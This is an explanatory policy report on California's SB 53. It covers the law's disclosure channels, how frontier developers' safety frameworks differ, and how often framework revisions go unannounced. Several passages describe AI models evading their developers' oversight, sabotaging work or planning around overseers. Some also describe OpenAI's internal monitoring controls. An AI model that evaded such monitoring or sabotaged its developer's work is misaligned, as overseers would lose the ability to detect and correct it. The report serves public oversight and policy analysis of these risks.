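# What California's SB 53 lets the public compare among frontier AI developers, and what it keeps hidden

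## What SB 53 requires and whom it covers

SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law about the largest general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. It has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires the biggest developers to publish how they assess and limit the risk that a model contributes to mass death or very large damage, and to send the state other reports that the public cannot read.

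In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required outside audits, a shutdown capability and safety protocols in place before training began. Newsom then convened an expert working group, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Wiener drew on that report to expand SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

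*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California is implementing the law, explains the reasoning behind that phrase. Policymakers who regulate AI early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may act too late. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. For the same reason, the law contains very few rules about what a safe model is. Large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, which they must then follow.

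### Models, developers and catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model, built on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), reinforcement learning or other material modification.

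A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to train one, so its duties can begin well before the public hears of the model. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory with a high-revenue parent company therefore counts as large, and a fast-growing start-up can become large at the start of a new year.

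Catastrophic risk has the longest definition and does the most to limit the law's reach. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
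- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. On a plain reading, ten thousand small frauds committed with the same chatbot would not qualify either, because no single incident would reach the $1 billion threshold. Since most of the law's disclosure duties refer to this definition, a developer can comply fully without publishing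 anything about bias, effects on children or errors in medical advice.

All frontier developers must publish a short release report with each new model, report critical safety incidents (four kinds of event defined in the law), avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and leave certain employees free to raise concerns. Large frontier developers must also write and publish a safety framework, add summaries of their risk assessments to the release report, send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use, and run an anonymous reporting line for staff. The law's civil penalties cover only large frontier developers and reach $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them.

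### The five channels

Information leaves a developer, or a developer's staff, by five routes.

| Channel | Who acts | What | When | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | How the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk, under ten headings listed in the law | Review at least yearly; publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Anyone |
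| Release report | All frontier developers; large ones add more | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, a way to make contact. Large developers add summaries of risk assessments and results, the extent of third-party involvement, and other steps taken under the framework | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company gives the state in writing | Staff of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) with a specific need to know |
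| Incident report | All frontier developers; members of the public may also report | Date, short description, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES, which may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies |
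| Employee report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents; nobody is obliged to report | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Any time | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act; the anonymous line reaches the company's officers and directors |

The public can see a developer's framework and release report, both subject to redaction. A developer may put the release report's required items in its system card, the longer report on tests and safeguards that developers already publish with a model. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Legislature and the Governor are to receive yearly accounts of incident and employee reports, but the state must anonymise and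 aggregate this information, so the accounts will not show which developer reported what. The statute does not provide for such accounts of internal-use summaries.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to handle safety risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower statute still protects other employees.

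### Which companies are covered

SB 53 creates no register of covered developers, and outsiders have trouble compiling their own because most developers don't disclose training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Revenue is easier to find, since listed companies report it and the press often has a figure for the rest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, covered 14 companies and found that only IBM and Writer published the compute for their final training run. Disclosure was weakest for the models that used the most compute, which are the ones SB 53 is about.

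Outsiders rely on estimates of training compute. The research group Epoch AI calculates them from a model's size and training data, or from the hardware used and how long it ran. Where a developer has released none of that, Epoch AI infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tested this last method on models whose compute is known, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, puts xAI's Grok-3 well over the threshold at 4.6 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 under it at 6.4 × 10^25. If the GPT-4.5 figure is too low by a factor of 2.2, that model is over the threshold too. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the group gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 and marked its figure "speculative", so the model may or may not have been a frontier model under the law. It gave no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3.

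Policy analysts writing about the same months disagreed on whether any model had crossed SB 53's compute threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, wrote that outside analysts estimated a few had, including recent models from OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current model met the threshold, which it placed several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. It also says that some five to eight companies were already covered, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Both statements can be true only if those companies had begun training larger models that nobody outside had seen. The claim about orders of magnitude is also hard to reconcile with the estimate for Grok-3, which dates from February 2025. Still, the analysts had no official figure to consult.

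The leading laboratories have probably crossed the threshold by now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed in its median scenario that the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, which would have put the leaders far beyond 10^26 operations during 2026. It projected about 30 notable models over the threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of about 10 to 80. That wide range shows how uncertain the position is for companies just behind the leaders. The projection also leaves out variants made by further training an existing model, although the law counts the compute used in that training towards the threshold.

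For some companies, even a published compute figure would not settle whether SB 53 covers them. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, considers a firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. If the original developer's compute counts, Airbnb could become a large frontier developer by adapting Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. If it does not, software firms could offer near-frontier models without any obligations under the law. Alibaba had not disclosed Qwen's compute, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could calculate the total. Curl raises a similar problem with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one and gets much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. Curl would count compute cumulatively but cover only firms with a substantial AI development business.

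A company that has published no safety framework may be under the threshold or may be breaking the law, and outsiders cannot tell which. A published framework is also weak evidence that the law covers a company, because the major developers were issuing them voluntarily before SB 53 existed. Other rules of this type share the weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the European Union's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order also rely on developers' own compute figures.

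Section 22757.14 requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year and recommend changes. The department must aim for definitions that are simple, that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", and that let a company know before training starts whether it will be covered.

These aims conflict. A developer can plan its compute in advance, but outsiders cannot see it. Capabilities cannot be known for certain before training, though outsiders can test them once a model is released. In *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for the bill's September hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that the California Department of Technology might look beyond compute and revenue to criteria based on capability. The department took public comments until 1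 June 2026. Its first report, due by 1 January 2027, is only advisory, because any new definition needs an act of the legislature. In November 2026 Singer, Bateman and colleagues still listed which companies to cover among the design decisions facing California.

### Why comparison matters

In the bill's findings, the legislature declared that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". Each of those depends on people outside the company using the information. A business customer choosing between two models can prefer the better-tested one if the test results are public. A rival can match a safeguard or advertise a stronger one. An engineer can take a job elsewhere, or ask management why a competitor publishes what their own company does not. All of them need published information from more than one developer, because even a frank report from a single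 developer gives them nothing to compare it with.

The committee's analysis noted that reports published with models vary widely in detail. It warned that this variation may give readers the false impression that some models are inherently safer than others. A developer that tests thoroughly and reports every failure can look worse than one that barely tests. In his July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener presented the bill as a way to level the playing field by turning voluntary commitments into common obligations.

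One of SB 53's findings calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law's operative sections make reporting mandatory but standardise very little. They list subjects to cover and leave the method, units and level of detail to each company. One argument for this flexibility is that testing methods change quickly, so a form fixed in 2025 could have left companies reporting on outdated risks. Singer and Phillips-Robins described the law as a flexible framework that companies fill in as they establish best practices. But the flexibility also means that two developers can both comply with documents that cannot be directly compared.

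Three questions therefore apply to each channel: whether the item is published, whether different developers publish it in similar terms, and whether an outsider can check it. From here on, a practice is "publicly comparable" if the answer to all three is yes. A model's release date qualifies because every frontier developer must publish it, a date means the same thing everywhere, and anyone can see when the product appeared. Risk assessments are harder to compare. If two developers each report that a new model stays below the company's threshold for biological weapons risk, whether they are making the same claim depends on where each company set its threshold and how it tested. Whether either claim is true depends on evidence that the company may not have released.

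## Safety frameworks: the same ten questions, answered in each company's own terms

Of SB 53's five channels, the safety framework is the only one whose contents bind the company that writes it. Section 22757.12(a) requires the framework to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. working national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
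3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risk and the safeguards against it;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, and deciding when a change to a model is large enough to require a new release report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering;
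8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that staff carry these processes out;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The law doesn't specify any test, capability level or safeguard, and each company sets the thresholds the law mentions. Even the item on third parties only requires a company to describe its approach, so a company could apparently comply by explaining that it seldom uses third parties.

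Several companies began to publish safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four more joined later, and twelve have done so. By the time California listed the ten subjects a framework must cover, each of these twelve had its own name for the document and its own terms for risk, and the law did not make them change either.

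### Two documents from one company

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two frameworks, one written for regulators and one that the company treats as its own policy.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect, and names it as its frontier AI framework under the law. It also keeps its older *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025, and describes it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic had already separated its documents in a similar way. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) presents a new Frontier Compliance Framework as Anthropic's answer to SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best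 practice should be. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page makes the same distinction.

To know what either company has promised, a reader must read both of its documents, which don't always use the same terms. OpenAI warns that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the law's compute thresholds. Internal governance is one of the ten required matters, but OpenAI's governance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases.

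The voluntary document can also be the fuller one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, researchers at SaferAI, compared company frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They could have scored either of Anthropic's texts, and chose the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its governance framework use different scales for the same danger. The Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. *Path to Astra*, an OpenAI post of 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. The governance framework has three numbered tiers. Tier 3 for cyber offence covers a model that, with tools and without human help, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, which is close to what OpenAI wrote about Astra. But the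 governance framework doesn't explain how the two scales correspond, so readers have to work that out themselves.

The split also affects enforcement, because a company must comply with its frontier AI framework, and both companies have said which document that is. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document therefore seems to fall outside that duty, though SB 53's ban on materially false statements would still cover it. The Attorney General might also contest the companies' labels, because SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a voluntary policy also fits that definition.

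This arrangement is partly due to European Union rules. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to twelve developers' frameworks, signatories must maintain a safety and security framework and give each update to the EU's AI Office, which supervises such models. OpenAI uses one public document, the Frontier Governance Framework, for both jurisdictions. It serves as the framework itself in California and as the public summary of a framework in Europe. The wording implies that there is a longer text that Californians cannot read.

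OpenAI's document serves both California's law and the EU's, and it uses the word "systemic" for California's catastrophic risks as well as the EU's systemic risks. It also has a category for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which is absent from SB 53's list of incidents. Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework listed cyber offence, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. OpenAI may have included manipulation because it was also writing for a European audience, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI worries more about manipulation than Anthropic does.

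The Code does help comparison in one way, by giving frameworks a common outline. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the Code, which moves from identifying risks to analysing them and then to deciding which are acceptable. OpenAI's governance framework follows the same order. SB 53 provides no common outline, because a company may cover the ten matters it lists in any order and under any heading.

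### Four companies on three of the ten matters

Three of the ten questions allow a direct comparison: capability thresholds, the use of third parties, and risk from internal use. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the table below relies mostly on *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* and *Indicator Risk Governance*, two comparisons published in November 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology.

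| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025); Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework, versions 2.0 and 3, as of November 2025 | Frontier AI Framework, as of November 2025 |
| Capability thresholds | Three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control | A tiered system in the compliance framework; separately worded thresholds in the policy | "Critical capability levels", described in words | Moderate, high and critical, tied to threat scenarios |
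| Who reviews the assessment | An internal advisory group; outside experts "may" contribute | Outside reviewers examine risk reports, and a trust approves the choice of reviewers (policy) | Internal councils review and approve response plans (version 2.0) | A leadership team decides on release |
| Coverage of internal use | "In some cases", for models that circumvent oversight | Sabotage and loss of control (compliance framework) | Tracks ability in AI research and "instrumental reasoning" | Development stops at the critical level |

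### Capability thresholds

The companies define their risk thresholds differently, for example on biological weapons. OpenAI puts a model in Tier 2 if it gives a novice (someone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline for that comparison is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment with no human involved.

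Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", according to the list of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). A threshold it added in March 2025 concerned a different user, a state weapons programme with moderate resources.

Meta starts from threat scenarios and asks whether a model can uniquely enable someone to carry one out. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta rates a model moderate if it gives no significant help, and may release it. A model that gives significant help but cannot yet uniquely enable a catastrophe is rated high, and Meta will not release it. At the critical level, Meta stops development. Google DeepMind describes in words how a model could give "uplift" (extra ability) to someone planning severe harm, or cause the harm itself.

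Suppose a new model helps a novice make a known pathogen, but only as well as rival chatbots already do. Under OpenAI's wording it reaches Tier 2, because OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Under Meta's wording it might never reach the critical level, because a model that does no more than its rivals arguably does not "uniquely" enable anything, though this depends largely on how Meta reads that word. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is closer to OpenAI's approach here, because its exclusion for public information does not cover what other foundation models supply. Two companies could therefore follow their own frameworks, get the same result from testing the same model, and publish opposite conclusions.

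The thresholds for AI research are even harder to compare, because Anthropic's concerns the pace of progress across the field, OpenAI's concerns an individual model, and there's no way to convert one into the other. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that its threshold refers to AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, with 2018 to 2024 as the reference period. OpenAI's Tier 2 for loss of control covers a model that is broadly equal to a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection.

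xAI measures harm. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes, xAI defines catastrophic misuse by expected deaths and economic damage. Those units resemble SB 53's own 50 casualties and $1 billion, but a test of a model's abilities does not produce a number of expected deaths. Someone has to model how the ability would lead to the harm. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of xAI's framework did contain specific capability thresholds and that the final version of August 2025 dropped them. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, scored above the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

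Even where the thresholds are clear, companies use judgement to decide whether a model has crossed them. OpenAI bases the decision on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It says some tests can rule out a dangerous capability, but reaching the level set for those tests does not prove the model has it. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

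A reader can therefore tell which companies describe their thresholds in more detail, but not which companies' thresholds are stricter. OpenAI's description is fairly detailed, with three tiers and examples.

### Third parties

Outside evaluation is easier to compare, because a company either commits to it or does not. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". This input could include independent evaluations, stress tests of safeguards when a model approaches a new tier, and expert opinions for the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends whether to deploy a model. The passage does not require OpenAI to seek any of it.

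Anthropic's commitment to outside review is firmer. Its policy requires risk reports, which since version 3.0 quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has separate sections on how the company selects outside reviewers of these reports, on their timing and access, and on what the reviews contain. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints part of Anthropic's board, has been able to request an outside review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. In another document Anthropic names outside organisations that have tested its models, including METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but this list does not commit it to further outside testing.

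For the other developers, the Future of Life Institute's comparison describes internal review. Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve plans for responding to a dangerous capability. Meta leaves the decision to a leadership team whose members it does not identify. xAI's framework identifies no oversight body.

Anthropic promises more outside review than OpenAI does, but the promise is in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so the duty to comply with a frontier AI framework probably does not cover it. Promises are also a poor measure of practice, since OpenAI could use outside evaluators for every model without having promised to. The release reports are more useful for comparing practice because large developers must summarise in them how far third parties were involved.

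### Internal use

SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight, so circumvention is only one example. OpenAI's governance framework covers released models and, "in some cases", models the company uses internally, with respect to risks from circumventing oversight. That is narrower than the statute, because an employee who misused an unreleased model to help build a weapon would create a catastrophic risk from internal use even if the model did not circumvent oversight.

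OpenAI does more than this in practice, but gives the details elsewhere. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI described its new controls in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and send suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

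OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a later post from September, gives early guidelines for the structured safety arguments that the company thinks should precede its largest training runs, and mentions that a framework to codify them is still being prepared. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment. These posts are more specific about internal use than the document OpenAI presents as its response to SB 53. But the company can change or drop their contents without publishing the justification that the law requires for material changes to a framework.

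Anthropic's compliance framework covers sabotage and loss of control, two of the main dangers when a company relies on its own models for research. In February 2026 Anthropic published a version of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. It had promised such reports for all later models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind tracks ability in machine-learning research and treats instrumental reasoning as a separate risk. Instrumental reasoning is a model's capacity to pursue hidden goals by planning around its overseers. Meta's rule that development stops at the critical level would apply before any release, so it also covers internal work, though crudely.

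These approaches cannot be ranked. OpenAI describes automated monitoring of its models' activity, Anthropic writes reports about individual models, and Meta has a stopping rule whose trigger outsiders cannot observe. OpenAI's formal framework looks narrow, but its blog posts describe some of the most detailed controls any of the four has published. Someone who read only the legally required document would probably underrate OpenAI.

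### The SaferAI scores

Outsiders have tried to compare the frameworks by scoring them against a common standard. The most detailed assessment, by Stelling and colleagues, first appeared in December 2025 and covers the twelve companies that published a framework after the Seoul summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

The researchers adapted 65 criteria for AI from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions and scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion. A score of 0% means the framework never mentions the criterion, 50% means it covers the criterion moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means the coverage could hardly be better. A phrase such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored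 three of the dimensions and another scored governance, and two more then checked the results for consistency. The team published the supporting quotations and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The table gives results for seven of the twelve companies, along with two figures for the whole group. The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it adopted all the best practices found among the twelve.

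| Company | Overall | Governance | Safeguards | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
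| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The widest gap is in governance, where the peer ceiling is 55 points above the median. Only Anthropic describes in detail anything like a chief risk officer, and the median score on that criterion is zero. Seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit. Most companies score near zero on finding kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed, and none reaches 25% on stating how much risk it will accept. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Plans for containing a model that escapes control mostly describe research still to be done.

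The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The ranking deserves more caution than the gaps. One point separates Anthropic from OpenAI, on a scale whose middle steps are 25 points apart. The order also depends on the method. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind here because its framework has more explicit commitments on modelling threats. AI Lab Watch, a rating site that also counts other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning, so readers can check whether they scored G42 generously.

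The scores measure what companies have written. A framework could score well for defining thresholds that are too high to catch anything, while a company with strong internal controls would score badly if its document were terse. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell which companies are affected.

Some of the documents have since changed. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite, and had reached version 3.4 by July. OpenAI published its governance framework in May 2026, after the assessment. The two highest scores therefore don't apply to the documents these companies now present as their SB 53 frameworks. *Silent Revision*, from September 2026, also covers twelve developers, but it measures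 how visible the revisions were and does not score the strength of the commitments.

### Whether the state should fix the terms

The usual argument for letting companies define their own terms is that nobody yet knows the right ones. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, wants the public to be able to see companies' safety practices, without rules that "lock in specific technical approaches". It argues for minimum standards that can adapt as consensus on best practice emerges, and made a similar case in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. Companies also know things about their models that a regulator does not, at least before release.

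Anthropic's record supports giving companies flexibility. In October 2024, a year after adopting its policy, Anthropic reviewed its compliance. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and had changed a test of autonomy that the policy described as a placeholder. It also found that its methods could not predict capabilities precisely enough to apply the policy's safety buffer, which was expressed as a sixfold increase in scale. Had California written those rules into law in 2023, companies would have had to comply in 2024 with a buffer that Anthropic could not measure. Flexibility also let Anthropic extend the testing interval to six months after missing the deadline. It gave reasons, including that rushed tests were worse tests, but outsiders had no standard by which to judge them.

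Another argument for SB 53 is political, since the alternative may have been no law at all. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's analysis of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

Critics reply that a company bound only by its own commitments has a reason to make weak ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that the law holds companies to their commitments but has no systematic way to verify that they keep them. Even with better verification, companies would still have a reason to avoid firm commitments. A company that writes "we will commission an outside evaluation of every new model" risks a penalty each time it fails to, while one that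 writes "we may" does not. Stelling and colleagues observe that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and they found discretionary wording throughout the frameworks, even on decisions as serious as pausing development. The law is meant to reward openness, but it could make frameworks vaguer.

The companies' differing terms also conflict with the California Legislature's findings, which call for standardised reporting. A customer or legislator who wants to know which company is more careful about biological weapons has to compare one company's baseline of 2021 tools with another's judgement about what a model "uniquely" enables, and the two can't be put on one scale.

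Changing science is a better reason to avoid standardising some of the ten answers than others. It applies to risk analysis, where nobody has a settled method and even the best practices of all twelve companies combined would score only 39%. It hardly applies to governance, where the companies' best provisions combined would already score 75%. Governance covers questions long familiar in other industries, such as whether an outside evaluator sees a model before release, who can veto that release, and whether an internal auditor checks the decision. The state could require every framework to answer those questions in the same form without prescribing the tests. It could also set a common baseline for thresholds, such as the tools available in a given year, without deciding how dangerous a model has to be before a company acts.

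Anthropic has moved some way beyond self-written frameworks. Its June 2026 proposal for federal law discusses catastrophic-risk testing of covered models and the licensing of evaluators as functions Congress might take on. Licensed evaluators would need shared methods, and their results would be much easier to compare than the current frameworks.

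## Changes to a framework after it is published

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can change its own framework after publishing it. Section 22757.12(b) requires a yearly review, and if the developer makes a "material modification," it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 does not define "material modification", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change triggers the duty to publish the new version and justify it. The law sets no standard for how long or specific the justification must be, and it does not require a list of what changed or a copy of the old text. A developer could drop a dozen promises, publish the new version with two paragraphs about how fast the field is moving, and apparently comply. Readers would have to find the old version and compare the two to learn which promises were gone.

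The EU's Code of Practice requires a little more. Signatories must attach a changelog to each update, stating how and why the framework changed, and must send the update to the AI Office within five business days. Explaining how the framework changed comes closer to listing the changes, but a company can still do it with one line per theme.

Outsiders judge a company's conduct against its framework, so a change that nobody notices also lowers or raises the standard without anyone noticing.

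### Measuring what a developer's account leaves out

*Silent Revision*, by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, examines how much a reader can learn about a revision from the company's own account of it. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with everything each developer had published about its changes. Some developers published a changelog or an announcement. Anthropic often published a redline, a copy of the text that marks every insertion and deletion. xAI published nothing about its four revisions.

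Zhu then broke the frameworks into commitments, which are statements in which a company binds itself to a practice, with wording as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who acts, how strongly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result.

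For every material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. If the account mentioned the commitment or its general subject without giving the direction or the substance, the change was partly announced. Otherwise it was silent. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify, and it comes in two forms:

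- strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Zhu found 21 material changes in Microsoft's February 2026 revision of its framework. Microsoft's six-item changelog announced 3 of them, partly announced 5 and omitted 13. The strict rate of silent changes, which includes those partly announced, is therefore 18 ÷ 21, or 0.86. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 13 ÷ 21, or 0.62.

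In one of the five partly announced changes, Microsoft changed its promise to discuss the framework every six months to a promise to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog describes this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which doesn't make clear whether the discussions became more or less frequent. SB 53 and the EU's Code also call for a review at least every twelve months, so Microsoft seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary practice with the legal minimum.

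### Results for the traced revisions

The table gives Zhu's figures for the eight traced revisions that came with an account, and for xAI's latest, which did not. The last column covers existing commitments that changed. Removing a commitment or moving it to another document counts as weakening it.

| Revision | New version | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Changed commitments that weakened |
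|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
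| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | June 2026 | 44 | no account | no account | 71% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Across the eight revisions published with an account of the changes, 64% of 392 material changes were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. These figures leave out xAI, which published no such account. If its 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to about 71%. The figures also leave out five Anthropic revisions published with redlines, which have a rate of zero because a redline shows every change.

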